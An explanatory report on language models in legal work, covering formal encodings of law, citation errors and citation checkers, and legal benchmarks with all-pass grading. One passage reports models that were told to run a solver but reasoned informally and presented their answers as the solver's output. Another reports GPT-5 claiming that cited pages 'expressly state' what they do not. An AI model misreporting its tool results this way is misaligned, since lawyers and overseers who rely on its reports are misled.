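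A perfect score on test returns doesn't prove a program correct. The returns covered only about 73% of the program's branches, the paths it can take depending on a taxpayer's circumstances. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 functions written by Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each one matched a reference version for every possible input. They succeeded for 43. The model had made errors in six of the other seven. In the seventh, the reference version was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit when the instructions allow $200,000.

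Tax forms are also unusually easy to encode because the tax authority has already done the hardest legal work by interpreting the statute and reducing it to numbered boxes.

### What a solver guarantees

If a correctly built solver derives a conclusion from encoded rules and facts, the conclusion is true in every situation in which those rules and facts are true. With Prolog, this also assumes that the encoding leaves out nothing relevant, because the solver treats whatever it cannot prove as false. The solver does not guarantee that the encoded rules match the law, that the encoded facts match what happened, or that the conclusion answers the client's question. In Maya's case, the solver correctly derived citizenship from a rule that misstated who counted as a father.

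Some mismatches arise because lawyers read more into a text than it strictly states. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements, accepting a conclusion only if it had to be true whenever the clause was true. Under this test, 71 conclusions that the original annotators had accepted did not follow. One clause let the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it. This does not strictly rule out purposes missing from the agreement, because the agreement may never state why the information was disclosed. A lawyer might well assume that the agreement states the purpose, but that assumption must be written down before a solver can use it.

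Models that translate contract clauses into logic add assumptions, some of which have no basis in the contract. One model, given a clause about returning materials, added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the agreement ends. The solver then applies any invented rules along with the contract's actual ones.

The models in this experiment also misreported the solver's results. Wang and colleagues gave five models the formal version of each clause and told them to classify it by running the solver. The models often reasoned informally and presented their answers as the solver's. Their reports conflicted with the real output in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (29% excluding programs that never ran). The informal answers were often more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% by reasoning informally, while the solver scored 74.5%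 using the same model's translations. But a reader would have believed a proof existed when it did not. The harness therefore has to run the solver itself and save the output.

People can also approve a bad translation. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four rules that a language model turned into code. Three were wrong even though a person had accepted them as correct. One of the three, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. Four examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they show how easy it is to miss a mistake when the code runs.

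To find out whether an encoding of a law is faithful, somebody has to compare it with something other than the encoder's own reading. Bae did this for South Korea's definition of a small or medium enterprise, using 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. A program based on Bae's reading of the law matched 83 to 86% of the disclosures. Adding one transitional provision, which let some firms keep their old status until March 2018, raised the match to 89 to 90%. Part of that provision is disputed, and in the 189 cases where Bae's reading and the alternative gave different results, the disclosures matched Bae's in 130. Companies can misunderstand the law too, so their disclosures are evidence of how people apply a rule, and a court could still disagree.

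### Reviewing an encoding once and reusing it

Defenders of formal methods can answer much of this by pointing out that an encoding fixes one reading of the statute, which experts can inspect, test and correct before anyone relies on it. A language model that answers directly interprets the statute again for every client, and its reading may change from one run to the next. If the review takes 200 hours and the program then handles 10,000 cases, the review time averages out to about 72 seconds per case. In the SARA experiment, GPT-4.1 got 39 cases right when it encoded the statute itself and 87 when it had the experts' encoding and worked examples.

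The argument is strongest for stable, detailed rules that apply to many people, such as those on taxes and benefits, and weaker for a contract that two companies will use once. Even a well-reviewed encoding needs another check whenever the law changes, and the Korean case shows that the important change may be in a transitional clause outside the main text. Any mistake left in the encoding will affect every similar case until somebody finds it.

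Even when an encoded statute is reused, somebody also has to encode the facts for each new client. GPT-5 still got nine SARA cases wrong when it was given the experts' encoding of the statute, and those cases were shorter and tidier than a real client's file. A person may therefore still have to review each result. The company Aethis takes this approach in a pilot described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026). A language model writes out UK immigration rules, software turns them into formal constraints, the system prepares an eligibility assessment, and a solicitor decides.

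Vague terms limit the reply further, because reviewers can approve a definition of "ordinarily resident" without settling whether it covers Ana. Bae found a similar limit in German rules that require hospitals to perform a minimum number of certain procedures. Insurers can challenge a hospital's entitlement if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the minimum that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%, and a program that encoded only the minimum would have classed all of those hospitals as not entitled.

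Formal methods can still narrow such a question. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make a conclusion follow, and that a lawyer accept or reject them. This develops the conditional answers of 1986. In Maya's case, it would again single out Ana's residence. An adviser can explain that the answer depends on that point, but a judge has to decide it, so a system that abstains on vague terms can only prepare a judgment, not complete it.

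## False, misread and outdated authorities

Unlike an encoded statute, a memo in ordinary prose relies on citations that somebody has to check for each new memo. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that chatbots invented, but an invented case is the easiest citation error to catch.

### Six kinds of citation error

A US case citation gives the location of the supporting passage. A lawyer might cite *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* as "217 F.R.D. 309, 322". The decision begins on page 309 of volume 217 of the printed series Federal Rules Decisions, and the supporting passage should be on page 322. The full citation ends with the court and year in brackets, here a federal trial court in New York and 2003. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) shows a real filing that cited this case correctly but attributed to it the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable", which the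 opinion does not contain.

Other examples come from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which collected errors from court filings, and *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested commercial research tools.

| Error | Example | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case | The model assembles a plausible name, volume and page from patterns in its training data |
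| False quotation | The sentence attributed to *Zubulake* | The model has the gist of a rule but not the wording, and puts a paraphrase in quotation marks |
| Wrong holding | Westlaw's AI tool reported that the court in *Doo v. Packwood* doubted a ban on running a grocery store; the court had reversed a ruling against the ban | Opinions repeat lower courts' rulings and the parties' arguments, and the model takes one of them for the court's own view |
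| Misgrounded citation | Lexis+ AI described the "clean-up" doctrine and cited a case about the unrelated "clean hands" doctrine | The search returns a passage with similar wording, or the model writes first and looks for a source later |
| Overruled or superseded law | Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the very case that overruled it | The old opinion's text never changes, and newer opinions describe the old rule |
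| Omitted controlling authority | A letter about a late deposit refund in California never mentions *Granberry* | The search ranks the case too low, or the database lacks it |

A wrong holding and a misgrounded citation can overlap. A wrong holding results in bad advice to the client, while a misgrounded citation may follow a true statement, so the advice is right but the lawyer can't support it in court with that citation.

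Overruled law can also reach the reader through a case that is still valid. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case that described *Casey* and had not been overruled, so checking the cited case's status would not have revealed the error. Magesh and colleagues also saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases without citing any source. They suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw's citator had marked with a red flag but left the sentences in place, which would have removed the reader's best clue to the error.

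### What researchers found in 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) measured what four general models remembered about US case law without a database to search. The study drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and asked the models 14 kinds of question, from whether a case existed to what it held. It counted answers that conflicted with the facts as hallucinations, but not refusals to answer.

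For nine kinds of question, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records. On these, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. They had no such records for the other five, including the question about the holding, so they asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its answers, and counted the pairs that contradicted each other. At least one answer in such a pair must be false. This method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum rate.

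The sample was random, and the models did better on prominent cases, so a lawyer who asked only about leading decisions would have seen fewer errors. The models did best when asked whether a case existed, but this was partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case, so there was little use in asking a chatbot whether a case it had just cited was real.

Vendors of legal research tools said that searching a legal database before answering would solve the problem. Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in spring 2024 with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools fail.

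"Hallucination-Free?" graded each answer for correctness and, if it was correct, for whether its sources supported it. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. A refusal, or a correct answer without sources, counted as incomplete. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI and gave incomplete answers to another 62% of the questions.

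An answer failed if it contained a single false statement, which put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, so better search would have helped it more than Westlaw's tool, where 61% of hallucinations involved errors in reasoning about what the tool had found.

The 17 to 33% range does not measure the error rate in everyday legal work, because the questions were deliberately hard. With 202 questions, each rate also has a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points. The range understates errors in one respect: an answer that was true but covered only part of the question counted as correct, so omitted authorities hardly affected the result. More than two years have passed, and all three products may have changed.

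### How a citation checker works

A checker first extracts each citation and looks it up in a database of cases. It has to compare the name as well as the number, because a false citation may contain a real case's number. One lawyer cited "Tinch v. Video Industrial Services" with a Westlaw number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Software can do this comparison without a language model.

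The weak point in automated citation checking is the database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and added 300 statements of holdings written by language models. They then gave several models web search and access to CourtListener, the free case database. An agent running GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) found every nonexistent citation and every mismatched name. But the test also contained 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. A sound checker would report such citations as "not found" so that a person could look elsewhere.

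Next, the checker compares each quotation with the opinion. Ordinary software can do this too, but lawyers' brackets and ellipses or errors in scanned text will break an exact match. If the software tolerates small differences, it may miss a misquotation that changes only a word or two. The researchers planted errors of this kind by replacing words with synonyms. GPT-5 caught 95% of them, while the other models caught between 31% and 79%. The GPT-5 agent also found mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs, such as "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all".

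Checking whether the passage supports the claim is harder, because someone has to understand both. Verma tested this step separately on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, some of them altered. The easiest alteration to detect replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, and the hardest changed only the page number. The model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page and had to decide whether the page supported the claim.

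The 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept any page on the right subject. GPT-5 accepted a page about casino competition in Atlantic City as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context. In roughly two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there, which would give a lawyer who read the explanation little reason to open the page.

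When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page for a passage that contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. A simple text search would have exposed those errors, so a checker should run one before it consults a model. It should also show the reader the passage itself, copied by software, instead of the model's description.

Verma also tried telling the models to verify the specific page. The models then found more errors but also rejected more correct citations. The table applies the results for court opinions to a hypothetical document with 100 citations, five of which point to the wrong page.

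| Model | Instruction | Wrong pages found (of 5) | Sound citations flagged (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Ordinary | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Verify the page | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Verify the page | 2.6 | 4.8 |

Verma concludes that the instruction makes models more suspicious of all citations but no better at telling good from bad. GPT-5.4's results fit that conclusion, but with the instruction Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages while its false alarms rose by only one point. Newer models may do better. The test may also understate performance, since a randomly chosen page sometimes supports the claim by chance. On a small sample, legal analysts agreed with the expected labels only 84 to 88% of the time.

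The test was easier than real checking in one respect, because it supplied the cited page, which a working checker has to fetch. In the experiment by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and GPT-5 caught only 53% of the wrong page citations. It caught 83% of the misstated holdings, which matter more. Overall, it found 84% of the planted errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, found 63% of the errors, and only about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. In a real brief with fewer errors, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

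Time is another limit. The GPT-5 agent took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, which typically contained two citations, and it reached its 30-step maximum on 29.5% of excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

The good-law check needs a commercial citator, since CourtListener's data don't cover it. The citator can flag a case automatically, but somebody still has to read the later case to see which points it affects. Language models may help with that reading. Verma replaced some citations with cases that the correct authority had distinguished or criticised, and the models caught 68 to 100% of them. Verma calls such cases especially challenging, but the models caught them at higher rates than wrong pages in court opinions. Fewer than 40 citations were altered in each way, too few to show whether these cases are harder or easier to catch. Both studies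 dealt only with case law, so they provide no evidence about repealed or amended statutes.

These steps cannot detect an omitted authority because there is no citation to look up. The checker has to research the question again, for example by listing later cases that cite the same authorities, and then compare the results with the draft. An omission may be the main error in an answer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded 13 models on 413 research questions written by practising lawyers. The answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria 29.5% of the time. Many of the other failures involved a missing statute, rule or controlling case.

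### Working from memory and working from documents

The agents in that benchmark could search the web and CourtListener, but 4.3% of runs met every criterion and then failed a separate source check, because a link was invalid or led to something other than the authority named. The 13 models passed both tests in about 27% of runs on average, so roughly one in seven of the answers that met every criterion failed the source check. Some of these failures may be harmless typing errors in a link. The check would also miss many misgrounded citations, because a working link to the right case does not prove that the case supports the claim.

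Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly with tools and 8.7% without them. Its partial-credit score fell less, from 85% to 63%. Training had evidently given it a good deal of law, but rarely everything that a complete answer required. On questions that depended on whether a rule was still in force, the models with tools were fully correct 28.7% of the time, close to their overall average, so outdated law was not a particular weakness.

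Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured how often ChatGPT fabricates citations by giving eight successive default models the same 92 requests for court documents, modelled on filings that had contained false citations. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as false if the case did not exist or the name did not match the number. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one false one about 22% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 is now several generations old, so the figures are mostly useful as evidence that newer models do not automatically fabricate less. The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, than the GPT-3.5 models.

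Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a broader test of memory, AA-Omniscience, for the testing company Artificial Analysis. The test asks factual questions in six fields, including law, and lets the model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 therefore has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 20% of its responses were false.

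Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate on this measure was 51% at maximum effort in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. These figures pool all six fields, and the rate for law could be quite different. When the test launched, no model led in every field (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, but that ranking is out of date.

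The picture changes when the model has the documents in front of it. Artificial Analysis also runs its own version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, with 120 private tasks, and compares every finished document with the client file. It counts a hallucination as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. These are the averages on December 3, 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*:

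| Model | Material hallucinations per task | Criterion pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (maximum effort) | 0.03 | 94.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (high effort) | 0.03 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 0.06 | 93.8% |
| Qwen4 Max | 0.36 | 91.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 0.75 | 91.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (maximum effort) | 1.68 | 96.0% |

Over 120 tasks, a rate of 0.06 per task means about seven material hallucinations, and 1.68 means about 200. Rates of 0.03 and 0.06 differ by only three or four hallucinations, too few to show that one setting is safer than the other. Of the models in the table, Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria but also made the most false statements, so a document can cover nearly everything graders look for and still mislead. Since version 1.1, a task with a material hallucination earns no credit.

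At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, but averaged only 0.06 material hallucinations per legal task, or one in about 17 tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only questions the model failed to answer correctly, while the second is an average over whole documents, in which many statements restate something in the file. The contrast still makes practical sense, because an agent drafting from a lease can copy the date from it, while an agent answering from memory has to recognise when it lacks the answer. A firm that uses such a model should therefore make it fetch each authority and work from the text, even for rules it seems able to state from memory.

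Artificial Analysis checks the documents for hallucinations against the client file, so its low counts do not show that the documents state the law correctly. A memo that accurately repeats an overruled case from an old letter in that file could pass with no hallucinations counted.

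## All-or-nothing grading of legal work

A memo with sound citations can still leave out the deadline that decides the case. To catch omissions, a test needs a list of everything a good document should contain and a rule for scoring incomplete documents. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and Vals AI's Legal Research Bench use the all-pass rule, which fails a document for missing a single item. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a revised version of Harvey's test, the leading model on November 19 met 96.30% of the criteria but passed only 27.08% of the tasks.

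### From short questions to whole documents

Early tests mostly avoided the problem by asking for short answers. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) collects 162 tasks, many written or selected by lawyers, from 36 sources. In 112 of the tasks, the model picks one of two answers, usually yes or no, and only seven tasks ask for free text. One task asks which of two bodies of law governs a contract. The prompt gives the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of commercial rules in force across the United States, governs sales of movable goods, while judge-made common law governs contracts for services and real estate. If Alice sells her bike to Bob for $50, the answer is the UCC because a bike is a movable good.

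Such answers are easy to grade and leave little room for dispute, but each task tests only one step of legal reasoning, so a model never has to spot the issue, find the rule and apply it to the same set of facts. LegalBench also has no long documents, because most models could read only a few pages when the project began, and it leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers disagree.

LegalBench no longer separates the best models. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard, dated October 13, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, and 18 models scored between 86% and 89%, including GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 64.37%. Vals AI has already retired another question-and-answer test, *CaseLaw* (2026), which covers Canadian court decisions, because scores had levelled off. Its best result was 79.31%.

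Harvey's earlier BigLaw Bench, from 2024, was a step towards whole documents. Harvey modelled its tasks on time entries, the records lawyers keep of the work they bill to clients. According to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), BigLaw Bench's rubrics add points for required content, structure and style and subtract them for hallucinations or irrelevant material. An incomplete answer could therefore still score well.

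Partial credit also affected a widely reported comparison between AI and lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) covered a test of three legal research products and ChatGPT, which all scored within four points of one another. Vals AI noted that products sometimes earned points for explaining why they could not find the right document. The newer all-pass rates are far lower, but they don't show that lawyers would do better, because they come from different questions and Vals AI and Harvey did not publish scores for lawyers working under the same conditions.

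*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) surveys how people and machines grade legal writing. It reports that in most new legal tests since 2025, an expert writes a rubric for each task and a language model checks the answer against it.

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task set in a fictional $458 million company takeover. The agent must search the target company's files for change-of-control clauses, which can end or alter a contract when the company gets a new owner. It then writes a memo for the deal team and the board. The files include eight major contracts and other papers that may or may not be relevant. The rubric has 57 criteria on nine issues that the test's designers planted in the files. Each issue has four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. One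 criterion is whether the memo states that an exclusive licence would stop being exclusive after the takeover. The agent gets credit for the task only if the memo meets all 57 criteria.

### The arithmetic of all-pass

Suppose an agent meets each of *n* criteria with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of meeting all of them is then:

P(all-pass) = *p*ⁿ

For the takeover memo, *n* is 57.

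| Chance of meeting each criterion | Criteria missed per memo, on average | Memos that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7 | 0.2% |
| 96.3% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 98% | 1.1 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 56% |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 89% |

To pass 90% of the time, the agent could miss only about one criterion in 540. The table also shows that steady progress can look like a sudden leap in the pass rate. Raising accuracy on individual criteria from 90% to 96.3% increases the pass rate by about 12 percentage points, while going from 96.3% to 99% increases it by 44.

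Real pass rates are usually higher than the formula predicts, partly because errors cluster. An agent that overlooks a contract fails every criterion about that contract. The same average number of errors is then concentrated in fewer memos, so more memos have none. In the extreme case, all the criteria on an issue would pass or fail together, so a memo would have only nine independent chances to fail. With *p* at 96.3%, it would pass 71% of the time. Real agents fall between 12% and 71% because they sometimes miss a whole issue and sometimes find the issue but get one amount wrong.

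Rubrics also vary in length. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and the other half 94, the average would still be 57. At 96.3% per criterion, the agent would pass 47% of the short tasks and 3% of the long ones, or 25% overall, about double the 12% it would pass if every task had 57 criteria. Differences in difficulty have a similar effect, since an agent can pass most of the easy tasks even if it fails nearly all the hard ones. Together, clustering and these differences between tasks could easily explain the leading model's 27.08% pass rate in Vals AI's version of the test.

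Drozdov and colleagues found that longer rubrics were harder to pass in Legal Research Bench. The 13 models passed 41.8% of the time on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of the time on questions with 13 or more. The benchmark's rubrics average 9.4 criteria, compared with about 60 in Harvey's benchmark, so a 40% pass rate on one is a very different achievement from 40% on the other.

### Legal Research Bench

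Fifteen practising US lawyers with an average of 15 years' experience wrote and reviewed 413 questions for Legal Research Bench, taking about four hours over each. They invented new facts so that models could not rely on remembered answers, and used AI only for light copyediting. At least one other lawyer reviewed each question. Drozdov and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were objective enough for lawyers to agree on. Where the law might change, the question gives a date for the answer.

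The rubrics contain only what the lawyers considered essential to a correct answer. Each criterion is worth one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and clears the source check. The benchmark publishes the share of points earned as a secondary score.

The agents can search the web and CourtListener, store the pages they open, and query those pages later. They have three hours per question, but 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

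One of the five public sample questions is about a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A financing company bought the trailers and leased them to the haulage company. The cooling units failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the haulage company stopped paying. Under Virginia's version of the UCC, a business that leases equipment this way must generally keep paying once it has accepted the equipment, and the financing company is not responsible for the defects.

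Three agents failed this question for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every criterion but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched CourtListener and earned 76% of the points. All three scored zero, although a lawyer would probably have had the least to fix in Claude's answer.

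The table shows six of the 13 models, which came out between February and June 2026.

| Model | All-pass rate | Weighted score | All-pass rate without tools | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 28.7 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 66.8 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 52.1 | $2.46 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 80.1% | 2.9% | 52.6 | $0.36 |
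| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112.3 | $1.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 94.4 | $1.90 |

Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher weighted score than Opus 4.8 but passed fewer questions, probably because its omissions were spread over more answers. The weakest model with tools passed more questions than the strongest model without them, so access to tools mattered more than the choice of model.

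Models that searched more did not get better results. Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of any model, while Kimi K2.6 made almost four times as many tool calls and passed about a third as often. This comparison is between models, so a given model might still do better if it searched more. Weaker models may search more because they fail to find or recognise what they need.

Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, by resolving conflicting precedents, comparing states' laws, or working out how two sets of rules interact. The models passed 20.4% of these questions and 29.9% of the rest. Rubric length does not explain the gap, because the rubrics for these questions were slightly shorter than average. Pass rates also varied by field, from 44.2% on health law to 14.9% on family law.

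Scores have risen since then. On the live leaderboard from Drozdov and colleagues, dated November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 55.29% each. These percentages match 116 and 115 correct answers on the benchmark's 208-question test set, so only one question would separate the top four. Opus 4.8 has 43.75% on the same board, close to its result on all 413 questions. The top score therefore rose about 12 percentage points in less than half a year, but some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.48%, below Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, slightly below GPT-5.5.

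Among the top models, prices differ far more than scores. Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question and took about five minutes, while Fable 5.1 cost $23.06 and took 57 minutes for the same result. Family law remains the weakest field. Gemini 4 Carbon did best there with 45.5%, or 10 of 22 questions, while the best models reached 80% in health law. The board's model-by-model results for reconciliation questions cover only 14 older models, so they don't show whether the latest models still struggle with conflicting authorities.

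### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Legal Research Bench requires agents to find the law, whereas most of the difficulty in Harvey's benchmark is in a client's files. Harvey broke real client matters into tasks and built fictional files around them. The 1,250 tasks it released cover 24 practice areas. Their instructions average 50 words and resemble a partner's request to a junior lawyer, so the agent has to work out which documents matter. LawSites points out that Harvey sells legal AI and that its team decided what counts as good legal work in the benchmark. The benchmark may still be reliable, but a high score means that a document met Harvey's own standard of completeness.

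Companies test models on separate tasks, 120 in the current versions, that Harvey keeps private. In the first results, from May 26, 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, 7.1%. Grupen and colleagues divided the practice areas into three groups. Opus 4.7 led on corporate transactions and funds, GPT-5.5 on work for regulated and young companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on privacy, tax and private clients. With pass rates this low, a few tasks could change the order within a group.

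By November 19, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.08% in Vals AI's revised version at $10.55 per task, about a fifth of what Opus 4.7 had cost in May. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Under all-pass grading, one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible, so the old version may have had up to 17 tasks that no agent could pass. The new harness also shortens the record of an agent's work when it grows too long, instead of letting the run fail as before, and reminds agents that stop early to submit their work.

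None of the five models that Grupen and colleagues named in May is on the November leaderboard, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of any change comes from better models and how much from a fairer test. The revised test is still hard. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5.00% of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.25%.

Claude Fable 5 led the first edition of Artificial Analysis's own version of the benchmark with 14.2%. The current edition gives no credit for documents with material hallucinations. Astra for Law 6.2 led it on December 3 with 20.8%, while Muse Spark 1.3, which met more of the criteria but made far more false statements, scored only 8.9%.

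### Tests from Switzerland, Germany and China

The American tests reveal little about legal systems in which lawyers reason mainly from a code. LEXam covers one such system, with 7,537 questions from 340 Swiss law exams in English and German. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) has 531 short questions and 596 cases in the form used in German law exams. In that form, the writer names the legal provision, defines its elements, ties each element to the facts and only then states the result.

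BenGER grades the cases on ten aspects, such as whether the answer finds the issues and applies the law to the facts, worth 100 points in total. The pass mark is low, as in German state exams, at 50 points. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69.3 points on the 15 cases written for the test and passed 93% of them. The same model passed 7.1% of Harvey's tasks. The tasks differ in many ways, but much of the difference in pass rates must come from the pass mark, since an average of 69 out of 100 would fall far short of passing under an all-pass rule.

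Nagl and colleagues also found that the leading commercial models tended to write more than 2,000 words with too little analysis of the facts, while models with downloadable weights more often wrote well-organised answers based on the wrong provisions. The second failure would be harder for a layperson to notice, because the answer looks like competent legal work.

Two Chinese tests cover more of the work lawyers do outside exams. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 850 questions on public legal advice, case analysis and document drafting, with about 12,500 rubric items. None of the ten models tested on it performed strongly.

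Jia, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Ready Jurist One*, built J1-ENVS, a set of six scenarios from Chinese legal practice that change as the agent acts. Their scoring method, J1-EVAL, measures whether the agent completes the task and whether it follows the required procedure. The best of 17 agents scored below 60% overall. Many showed good legal knowledge but had trouble carrying out the procedure, a weakness that grading only finished documents might miss.

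### Is an incomplete draft still useful?

Harvey defends the all-pass rule by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". A missed risk could change the price or be discovered only after the sale. Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it seems sound. Many failed answers in Legal Research Bench lacked something essential, such as a controlling case.

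One objection to all-or-nothing grading is that a lawyer who receives a memo with 56 of 57 points right can add the last one and finish much sooner than by starting from nothing. BenGER offers some evidence that imperfect AI output helps. Participants, most of them law students, solved cases within two hours, either with or without AI. Those who used it scored 15.7 points higher on average, and the gain was still about 14 points when people graded a sample of the answers without knowing who or what had written them. But the experiment measured quality rather than time saved, and participants with AI scored about the same as the leading models did alone, apparently because they did not correct enough of the models' mistakes to do better.

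A draft saves less time when its omissions are hard to spot, because the lawyer doesn't know in advance what is missing. Suppose the takeover memo would take ten hours to write from scratch, six of them spent reading contracts. If the agent's memo lacks a severity rating, the lawyer can see the gap and fill it in minutes. If the agent overlooked a clause, the lawyer may have to read the contracts to find it, and the draft then saves at most four hours. All-pass grading treats these two omissions alike, and so does a partial score that gives them equal weight.

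Partial credit can also distort scores by penalising the same mistake more than once. An agent that misreads one date may lose points for the deadline, the amount owed and the recommendation. Nagl explains that German exam law forbids examiners to penalise an error again in later steps that depend on it. All-pass grading avoids this double counting because a document that fails one criterion fails outright, however many others it fails.

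German exam law also forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, a rule that is harder to reconcile with all-pass grading. Such a solution can fail a criterion in a fixed rubric if the rubric's author did not foresee it, and failing one criterion fails the whole document. Legal Research Bench largely avoids this problem by using only questions with objective answers, but it therefore leaves out strategy, negotiation and drafting choices, where much of a lawyer's value lies.

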